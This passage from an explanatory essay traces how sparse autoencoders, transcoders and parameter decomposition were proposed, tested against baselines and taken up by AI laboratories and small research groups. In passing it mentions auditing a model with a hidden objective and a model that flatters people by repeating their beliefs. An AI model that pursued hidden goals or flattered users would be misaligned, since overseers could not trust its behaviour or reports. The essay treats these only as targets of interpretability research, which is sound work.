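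Smith and colleagues could not tell why, but they suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. The dictionary may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might correct.

The team decided to give lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They said this result alone would not have convinced them, but other groups had also reported failures, and the few successes against proper baselines tended to involve simple concepts or contrived settings. They still thought the method was useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

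The comparison slightly understates what the dictionaries contributed. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, so the linear probe could not learn them either.

### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and front-page headlines. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both this study and the Google DeepMind post, so the two are not fully independent.

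For each task, the researchers ranked dictionary features by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples, then trained a simple classifier on the top 16 or 128. To judge whether this was useful, they imagined a practitioner who already has five ordinary kinds of classifier and picks whichever does best on validation examples. They measured how well the chosen classifier did on new examples, then added the dictionary classifier to the practitioner's options and repeated the test.

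With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose the dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a classifier may score best on the validation examples by chance. The researchers then tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and randomly flipped labels, all conditions in which a dictionary might help more. They found no meaningful average benefit in any of them.

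The researchers also tested classifiers on altered inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in several languages, but other features may not.

Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for dictionary features in October 2024, on a task about biology. They used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly looked at the last token. When the latter adopted the same approach on 60 datasets, the share of tasks on which the dictionary won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary classifiers were still looking only at the last token, so the researchers gave them a way to use the whole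 prompt as well:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), summed over the tokens t

Here xₜ is the activation at token t and v is the direction the classifier reads. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose activations lie further along another learned direction. Against this stronger competition, the dictionary's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* recounts that promising results disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". Across eight sparse autoencoder designs, from the 2023 version to recent ones, results on the probing tasks showed only a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant. The laboratories had put much of their technical work in 2024 into those new designs.

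A partial exception came from a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where a single feature led the researchers to sentences with the wrong label. Three language models re-judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. An ordinary classifier also exposed the problem, but the single feature did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the classifier had learned from the faulty labels while the dictionary had learned without labels.

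### High scores from untrained networks

Dictionaries had also scored well on standard quality tests, such as whether a language model can describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much those scores depend on what the model being analyzed has learned. This paper, since retitled, is the study of random transformers that included the controls missing from the volunteers' paper.

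Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As another control, they replaced each word fed to a trained model with fresh random numbers, which removed all information about the text. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in new examples had activated that feature.

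In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. As in Anthropic's 2023 control with shuffled weights, a high score did not prove that the model had learned the feature. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. The 2023 volunteers took their scores from that model, so the finding may weaken their evidence less than it weakens similar claims about larger models.

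Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate the two. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token, and from these the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that responds only to the word "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low. This was a real difference between the dictionaries that the usual scores had not captured. In chess, other researchers have found that dictionaries extract much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

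### The 2022 experiment under harder conditions

In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* returned to Conjecture's experiment on artificial data, which readers had thought too easy. The new study used far more features in fewer dimensions:

| | Conjecture, 2022 | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 512 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 |
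| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 |
| Features active at once, on average | 5 | 20 |
| Autoencoder designs | L1 penalty | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself. Every autoencoder had the right number of directions and the right average number of active features, advantages that nobody has with a real model.

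When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered three, counting a feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. Its reconstructions still explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data, so someone who looked only at reconstruction would have thought BatchTopK was working.

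Real features are not equally common, so the researchers also tried frequencies from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. In this test, TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three methods recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained 71% of the variance. The features recovered were almost entirely the most common ones.

This does not refute Conjecture's result. Others reproduced that result on the easier data, and the new study did not test the original L1 design on the harder data. TopK's near-perfect score shows that a sparse autoencoder can handle 32 features per dimension under some conditions. But the new result undermines the inference many people made after 2022, that because the method works on artificial data, it finds a language model's features.

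With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore captured most of the feature activity in the data even though it missed over half of the features. That may be enough to describe typical behaviour, but not to produce the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted.

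The test may also be harsher than a real model. In 100 dimensions, with 20 random directions active at equal strength, the false reading for an absent feature is typically about √(20/100), or 45%, of a real feature's strength. The same study's dictionaries for a real model had 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions. If those directions were also random and equally strong, the figure would be √(160/2,304), or 26%. The artificial data had a realistic ratio of features to dimensions but much more interference. However, they lacked the correlations between features found in real data. On SynthSAEBench, which includes such correlations, TopK again did best and the other three designs recovered features poorly.

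### Dictionaries with random parts

The same researchers then trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three kinds that could not learn freely:

- **Fixed directions:** The dictionary's directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Fixed triggers:** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance decides what each feature responds to. Only its threshold and its direction in the dictionary can change.
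- **Restricted directions:** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the standard tests measure whether a dictionary has learned the model's features, ordinary training should win easily. The BatchTopK results were:

| | Fully trained | Restricted directions | Fixed directions | Fixed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
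| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The editing test transfers features from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is higher when the edit changes the intended fact and leaves the others unchanged.

To test interpretability, one copy of a language model described each of 200 features, and another copy used the description to judge which texts activate the feature. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. Features from the partly random dictionaries had descriptions as sensible as "words expressing kindness", which would have looked like evidence of success without the comparison.

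One reason for the near-ties is the size of the dictionaries. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance, and the concept test uses the best match. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

The restricted dictionaries are less random than they sound, however. The researchers calculated that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting direction in 2,304 dimensions, and inferred that these dictionaries could not have aligned with real features. But a direction does not have to match a feature that closely to represent it. Let r be the starting direction and t a true feature at right angles to it. The rule allows

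d = 0.8r + 0.6t

which has a cosine of 0.6 with t, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. So training could have turned every direction a long way towards a real feature. The researchers did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows at most about 0.3 of the feature. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this objection explains part of the result at most.

The dictionaries with fixed directions are a better control. They nearly matched ordinary training at detecting concepts but did much worse at reconstruction and editing. Across two models and three layers, ordinary training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. Training evidently adds something, though less than one would guess from the scores alone.

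### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders of the method accept most of these results but question what follows from them. According to *Position*, nearly all the failures come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance. A probe for harmful intent, for instance, starts with examples of harmful intent. The 500 concepts in a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues were also named in advance. Prompting and several other methods beat dictionary features at detecting these concepts, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about them.

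One would expect a dictionary to lose such contests. It computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than the activation itself, all of which is available to a linear probe. The probe is also trained on labelled examples of the exact concept being tested. But someone has to choose that concept first, whereas a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. If a newspaper wants to know why people click on some headlines, a researcher can look for dictionary features that predict clicks and read their descriptions. These might point to a familiar concept, such as surprise, that nobody had thought to test.

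This argument fits the record well, because the method's most useful results in auditing and in the study of emergent misalignment were discoveries of this kind. But the argument was made after the failures, and Rajiv Movva, a co-author of the position paper, had also led the work on headlines. Sparse autoencoders are also not the only way to list unknown concepts. Clustering methods can do something similar, and Kantamneni and colleagues also found their datasets' hidden flaws with ordinary classifiers, by checking which text activated the classifiers most. To show that the method is worth adopting, defenders need to compare it with other discovery methods.

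Marks, who led Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, also objected under Google DeepMind's post that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. The experiment relied on the assumption that a classifier using a few sensible concepts generalises better than one that uses everything. Marks argued that this need not be true, so the experiment may have tested the assumption instead of the quality of the dictionaries. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a small gap in performance would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts.

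Marks thinks interpretability may be less valuable for discovery than for cases where nobody can collect examples that separate good reasoning from bad. For instance, whenever people are right, a model that tells them what they already believe gives the same answers as a model that tells them the truth, so examples of correct answers don't distinguish the two. A researcher who could read the models' features might be able to tell them apart.

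In an earlier project, Marks and others had used this approach on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. The classifier had learned to rely on gender, and the researchers removed the features that looked related to gender, without needing examples in which gender did not predict profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepted that this showed the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thought the approach could work where no such simple fix exists.

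### Features with predictable effects

The weak tests also leave open whether the features are meaningful. A test that gives trained and random dictionaries the same score has failed to distinguish them, but this is not evidence that they are the same. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes this distinction and calls its findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Better evidence has to come from other tests. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of the dictionary and the language model to predict which words each feature should make more likely, without looking at any text. They counted a feature as having a clear meaning if those words were closely related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this standard.

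They then removed some of these features while Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B processed text. They paired each one with a feature of matched size that was active at the same point but had failed the check. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature with a clear meaning changed the model's score for the related word more than removing the other feature did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the features with a clear meaning and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

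So at least some features do what their weights suggest. But Liu and Deng compared features within trained dictionaries, so it is unclear how many directions in a random dictionary would have passed the same check. The one-quarter figure also depends on thresholds they set by inspecting examples. The features that failed may have other effects inside the model, such as directing its attention, but a list of related words cannot explain them.

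### What would settle the argument

A controlled audit would be the most direct test. Researchers could give several models different hidden faults, without leaving documents about those faults in the training data, and randomly assign investigators to work with or without sparse autoencoders. Both groups would have access to the model's activations and other good tools, and the cost of training the autoencoders would count against the budget. If the method is as good at discovery as its defenders believe, the group using it should find more faults. Anthropic's 2025 audit did not include this comparison, and Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had proved a strong alternative.

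A more recent comparison at Anthropic, published on its interpretability team's Transformer Circuits Thread, has a similar gap. It tested one kind of sparse autoencoder against another, so it cannot show whether an auditor needs one. The newer kind, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, summarises a whole turn of conversation. A Claude model preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but ordinary features were better at identifying which turn they came from, by 95% to 74%.

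Partly random dictionaries could also serve as a control for discoveries. Someone could repeat OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment with a dictionary of fixed random directions. An equally good explanation would mean that the learned features contributed little to the original finding. If the search failed to find an explanation, the near-ties on standard tests would matter much less.

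A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested testing whether the dictionaries help predict something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. This is fairer to the dictionaries than detecting harmful intent, because people label harmful prompts using their own idea of harm, which may differ slightly from the model's. A dictionary that accurately captured the model's idea would then score lower. If dictionary features predicted refusals on unfamiliar prompts better than a linear probe, the earlier failure would look like a mismatch of definitions. If the probe did better again, defenders of the dictionaries could no longer attribute its advantage to the labels.

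## What the episode shows about small groups

Sparse autoencoders occupied three large laboratories and many other researchers for more than two years, whether or not they deserved it. If a small group can start something on that scale, people with little money can influence what much richer organisations work on. But setting an agenda takes several steps, and different people took them:

| Step | Who took it for sparse autoencoders |
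|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Anthropic, in its September 2022 paper on superposition |
| Proposing the method | Academic researchers invented sparse coding, Anthropic listed it as an option, and Conjecture and Anthropic each tried autoencoders |
| Showing that it works | Conjecture on artificial data, the volunteers on Pythia, Anthropic on a one-layer model |
| Scaling it | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
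| Keeping others at it | Mainly Anthropic with its 2023 study and Google DeepMind with Gemma Scope |

Outside researchers contributed most at the third step, demonstration. It probably takes the fewest resources of the five steps, and being early matters most there because people learn less from a second demonstration than from the first. Even so, Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's demonstration saved four months at most. Outsiders contributed almost nothing to scaling, because only the companies can read the activations of their own models.

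Once the method existed, outsiders also began to identify open problems. After both 2023 papers appeared, Sharkey listed the problems that remained with sparse autoencoders: they shrink the strengths of features, probably split features too finely, don't show how features interact, and deal poorly with attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). Wright and Sharkey measured the shrinkage a few months later, and the laboratories soon had ways to avoid it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gave a much longer list, covering the whole field. Sharkey wrote it at Apollo Research, with co-authors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

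### A small team in a company with $10 million

Conjecture was a professional organization, though small compared with Anthropic. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, including the former head of GitHub and the two founders of the payments company Stripe. It grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023. The volunteers who took up its method lived on grants of tens of thousands of dollars.

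The December 2022 report had three authors, a much smaller group than Conjecture as a whole. An outside researcher who knew the company's work estimated that the report took about three people two weeks. Conjecture was then working in sprints, starting a new project every couple of weeks and moving on if the results were not promising enough. The report itself therefore cost very little. But nobody knew in advance which sprint would matter, and investors had to pay for all of them, so the full cost of a result like this for a small group includes the other sprints.

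In November 2022, a month before the report came out, Conjecture shifted from this work to a new plan to build AI systems that reason in human-like ways. Many of its interpretability researchers then left, including Sharkey, who continued the work at Apollo Research. The research survived because people kept working on it after they changed employers.

These groups were also connected to one another. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, which made the Pythia models that the volunteers studied. Conjecture also acted as fiscal sponsor in London for MATS, the mentoring programme that supported Cunningham. The small groups in this episode formed a community that shared people, models and funders, and a team without those connections might have done much worse.

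### The June 2023 critique

Six months after the report on sparse autoencoders, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture online. They judged most of its research to be low quality and below the bar for funding. They doubted that all of Conjecture's research combined would meet the standard of a workshop paper, one of the less demanding kinds of academic publication. They also complained of unstated assumptions and cherry-picked evidence, and thought the company published too readily, which made good work harder to find.

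Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They objected that it dealt with strategies they had since dropped and that it drew on private discussions, which the critics mostly denied. But they agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already written this publicly.

The critics discussed three pieces of Conjecture's work in detail: an essay that treats language models as simulators, a study of how a network divides its activations into geometric regions, and a policy on keeping dangerous findings secret. They mentioned sparse autoencoders only in passing. One reader protested that Conjecture's work on sparse coding and on weight matrices had led several independent researchers to change direction. The critics welcomed this and asked whether those researchers had produced anything worth reading. Within weeks, Riggs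 posted his first features from Pythia-70M.

The later success of sparse autoencoders does not refute the critics, who had said that *most* of the research was poor. Conjecture's defender argued that a company looking for rare, large successes should expect many failures and should be judged by how it chooses and drops projects. The critics asked how anyone could judge an organisation except by its output, and pointed out that failures cost money too. Both arguments are reasonable. But the critics had examined the company's output carefully half a year after it released what was probably its most influential interpretability result, and they passed over that result. A funder who followed their advice then could not have known what it was missing.

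### What quick publication achieved

Sharkey later argued that the outcome partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results. He wrote that the report had let two teams explore complementary directions at the same time, and that such benefits become visible only after a while.

The volunteers built on the report, but Anthropic's team was already training sparse autoencoders when Hume commented on the report. Speed mattered for the volunteers. If Conjecture had spent another ten months polishing the report into a paper, the paper would have appeared at about the same time as Anthropic's study, and the volunteers would have had nothing to start from in the spring of 2023. Publishing early also brought early corrections. A reader spotted the effect of dividing the penalty by the size of the dictionary, and the volunteers removed the division six months later.

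The report's roughness is harder to defend. Its useful part was also its most careful, the experiment on artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer and other people could repeat the test. The language-model results were the roughest, and Sharkey later wished he had left them out, or at least not given a figure for the number of features. Conjecture also did not release its code, so the volunteers had to write their own before they could do anything new. The episode therefore supports publishing a clean, narrow result as soon as it exists, preferably with the code, but gives little support to publishing everything else along with it.

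### Conditions that helped

The volunteers could train a dictionary in under an hour on one graphics card, so a wrong guess set them back an afternoon. This kind of work is still within reach of small teams. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers trained dozens of dictionaries, each in about 12 hours on a single card, including the partly random ones that exposed weaknesses in the field's standard tests.

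Open models mattered as much. Without Pythia and GPT-2, outsiders would have had to train their own language models, as Conjecture did, and other people would have had trouble checking the results. The people who make an open model seldom know what others will do with it. Conjecture's critics wrote that EleutherAI had mostly failed in its AI safety aims, though they granted that its open models had made some valuable safety research possible. Much of the early evidence for sparse autoencoders came from Pythia, one of EleutherAI's model families.

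Laboratory staff also read the forum where Conjecture and the volunteers posted. Bricken commented on a draft of the Conjecture report, Hume described Anthropic's own experiments in a comment below it, and Lieberum, later at Google DeepMind, criticised the artificial data. An academic journal would have taken months to arrange the same exchange and might have picked reviewers who did not work on the problem. Forum posts still reach laboratory staff. One of the improvements to the Jacobian lens that Anthropic reported in October 2026 came from a post on the forum LessWrong about a variant called the R-lens.

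Perhaps the most important condition was that Anthropic had posed the problem first. By December 2022 many interpretability researchers had read its paper on superposition and wanted to know how to undo it. When Conjecture offered an answer, it did not have to persuade readers that the question mattered.

None of this explains why sparse autoencoders succeeded where other projects did not. Conjecture's projects on weight matrices and on geometric regions were also cheap and came from the same company at about the same time, but neither project produced a standard tool at the laboratories.

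### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present in an activation, but not how the model computed them. Suppose one feature before an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames, and another after it responds to surnames in general. The first may help cause the second, but its influence passes through many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the text. So a researcher can measure the connection on one input without knowing what it will be on the next.

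Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by replacing the layer. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the layer's input x and has to predict the layer's output y:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c),  ŷ = b + D f(x)

L(x) = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

With a transcoder in place of each MLP layer, feature i in an early layer contributes directly to feature j in a later one by the amount

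fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream and wⱼ is the direction that feature j detects. If feature i has strength 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. In another text, where feature i has strength 1, it is 0.4. Only the strength depends on the text. The 0.4 is a fixed property of the two features, so a researcher can read it off the weights once and use it for every input. (Contributions that travel between tokens through attention need an extra term.)

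The three researchers tested transcoders on GPT-2 small and on two Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as sparse autoencoders did, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders only. They also examined 50 features of each kind without knowing which kind they were looking at, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

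They tested whether the fixed connections were informative by trying to work out what some features did without reading any text that activated them. One feature in GPT-2 small took its input from earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it fired on semicolons inside academic citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", then checked the text that activated it and found they were right.

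The two lead authors were at Yale and Columbia, Yale supplied the computing power, and small grants paid for much of their time. In these respects they resembled the volunteers of 2023. But they wrote that Anthropic's researchers and another group had already proposed their idea without exploring it in detail, and they thanked Joshua Batson of Anthropic for a conversation that led them to try it. Their third author, Neel Nanda, had co-written Google DeepMind's paper on gated autoencoders two months earlier. The team was therefore mixed, if outside researchers are people who do not work for the large laboratories, and people at two of those laboratories helped its students choose a problem.

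### Anthropic's circuit tracing

The idea returned to Anthropic in March 2025, when Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs that show how features in a language model lead to one another and finally to the next token. They wrote that the core logic of their graphs was "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. This acknowledgement is much clearer than any in the history of sparse autoencoders, where Anthropic credited Sharkey with focusing on the method but described its own work as parallel.

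Anthropic's main addition was the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace several that would otherwise pass the same information from layer to layer, which shortens the graph. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing its first letter. The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which met in features that promote the answer "DAG".

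Ameisen and colleagues then changed the strengths of features in the original model to check whether the graphs predicted the effects. The graphs predicted them roughly, and better for nearby layers than for distant ones. In a small research model, replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged about half the time. Like those of Dunefsky and colleagues, the graphs treat attention as given, so they cannot explain why a model attends to one word and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how B came to be marked as correct.

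Scaling again required a laboratory. The Anthropic paper had 27 authors, and its largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For outsiders applying the method to Google's open models, the paper estimated that one advanced graphics card would need about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours, or 160 days, for a larger version on Gemma 2 9B.

Anthropic lowered this barrier by publishing code to make the graphs for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), members of its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire together reported replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can inspect the features of open models.

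The sequence looks a lot like that of sparse autoencoders. A laboratory suggested a direction, people with little money showed that it worked on small open models, and the laboratory scaled it up. Anthropic might have built the same thing without the students, since it already had the idea, and Ameisen and colleagues name a second group that had built similar graphs. But the students' method is visibly part of what Anthropic built. There is no equally direct evidence that the volunteers influenced Anthropic in 2023.

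### BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders

Bart Bussmann and co-authors proposed two of the newer designs for sparse autoencoders, BatchTopK in 2024 and a Matryoshka version in 2025. Both are small changes that take little compute to test. Suppose an ordinary TopK autoencoder keeps the two features with the largest readings for each token. If the readings are 6, 5, 4 and 1 for one token and 3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for another, it keeps 6 and 5 for the first and 3 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK instead keeps the four largest readings across both tokens, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the token with more to describe gets three features and the other gets one.

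The Matryoshka design addresses a fault called feature absorption. A large dictionary may have a feature for American cities and separate ones for New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty favors activating one feature instead of two, so the general feature may stop firing on those two cities, and anyone using it to find American cities would miss the largest ones. The small inner dictionary of a Matryoshka autoencoder is too small to include a New York feature, so its general feature must still cover New York.

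Other researchers took up both designs quickly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counted them among the state of the art, even though they did badly in its test on artificial data. Anthropic took them up less. Ameisen and colleagues mentioned Matryoshka autoencoders as a possible remedy for features at the wrong level of detail, but they used JumpReLU, which came from Google DeepMind, for their own transcoders and thanked Rajamanoharan for advice on implementing it. Outside proposals have to compete with components that a laboratory can get from another laboratory, along with help from the people who built them.

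### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's next major proposal, parameter decomposition, is a better test of what small groups can do, because he and his colleagues took the first three steps themselves. It splits up a model's weights, which do the computing and stay the same for every input, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe the model's activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues) introduced the first version in January 2025. Braun and Sharkey had co-written the Conjecture report.

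The current version writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, so that its effect on an activation x is

Wx ≈ Σ (v_c · x) u_c, summed over the parts c

Each part measures how far x extends along one direction, v_c, and writes that amount along another, u_c. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by five can be split into two parts, one for each operation. If the input is (3, 0), the output is (6, 0) with or without the second part, so the model does not need that part for this input. The aim is to find parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

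It is hard to tell which parts the model does not need. One could remove all the apparently unnecessary parts at once and check that the output stays the same, but two errors might cancel. If removing part A raises the output by 1 and removing part B lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged even though the model was using each of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the 2025 version, therefore removed random combinations of parts, either fully or partially. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched during training for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. A decomposition that holds up under this search is less likely to depend on errors that happen to cancel.

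Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found parts that people could interpret. The method also worked on attention layers, where sparse autoencoders and transcoders have struggled, and showed single computations spread over several attention heads. As a proof of concept, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions. In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models that people care about.

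The authors worked at Goodfire or MATS, apart from one independent researcher. Others have extended the approach. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier version to GPT-2 small, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable one. The large laboratories seem to have noticed parameter decomposition but not adopted it. Ameisen and colleagues cited it two months after it appeared, as one of several alternatives with some early small-scale success. Sparse autoencoders took 17 months to get from the Conjecture report to Claude 3 Sonnet, and it has been 23 months since parameter decomposition appeared.

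Parameter decomposition may still need more time, but it also faces less demand from the laboratories than sparse autoencoders did. In 2022 Anthropic wanted to break a model down completely into parts that people could understand, and sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to do that. Parameter decomposition could offer a better way, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from that goal in 2025, and Lindsey has since described a similar shift at Anthropic. A small group can improve a method, but it has much less influence over whether the laboratories keep pursuing the goal that the method serves. Sharkey's group would probably do better to use its method to explain a case of unwanted behaviour in a current model than to decompose a larger model for its own sake.

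### Why one success gives no success rate

This history is worth telling because sparse autoencoders became famous. Had the laboratories ignored them, few people would now read the Conjecture report, and nobody would ask what it shows about small groups. A case picked for its success can show that such a success is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. The history of sparse autoencoders is consistent with one success among ten comparable methods proposed by outsiders in those years, a rate of 10%, or one among five hundred, a rate of 0.2%.

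Transcoders and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs have the same selection problem, since they too are known because people used them. Parameter decomposition is slightly better evidence because its outcome is still open. But it comes from some of the same people, and their first success makes others more likely to read their second proposal.

A fair sample would start from a list drawn up before the results were known. Grant records are a good source because they include projects that never led to a paper. One could take every interpretability project that MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and Conjecture supported in 2022 and 2023, and check whether each changed anyone's work at a large laboratory within three years. Counting only published posts would overstate how often small groups succeed. Even Conjecture, which published readily, had a secrecy policy that may have kept some of its research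 unpublished.

The sample would also need projects from inside the laboratories. Even if only one outside project in fifty changes what others do, the rate for laboratory projects might not be much higher. Anthropic spent much of a year on models without superposition before giving up, and the public knows this mainly because the company chose to describe it. The comparison should also include costs, because laboratory projects that succeed twice as often but cost a hundred times as much are not obviously the better investment.

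Such a study would have to be fairly large. If one project in fifty succeeds, a sample of fifty has a 36% chance of containing no successes, and it takes about 150 projects to bring that chance below 5%. The researchers would also have to decide when a project has failed. In November 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture posted work that used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split weight matrices into simple parts. By 2024 it would have counted as a failure. Yet Bushnaq and colleagues explain their method by comparing it with that technique, and *Weights Read and Write Features* cites the 2022 post. If parameter decomposition becomes widely used, the post will look like an early step towards it.

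It would be safer to track people as well as projects when judging grants. The Long-Term Future Fund had been paying Riggs for other work before he found sparse autoencoders. A count of successful proposals would treat that earlier grant as a failure, although it kept him in the field until he found the right problem.
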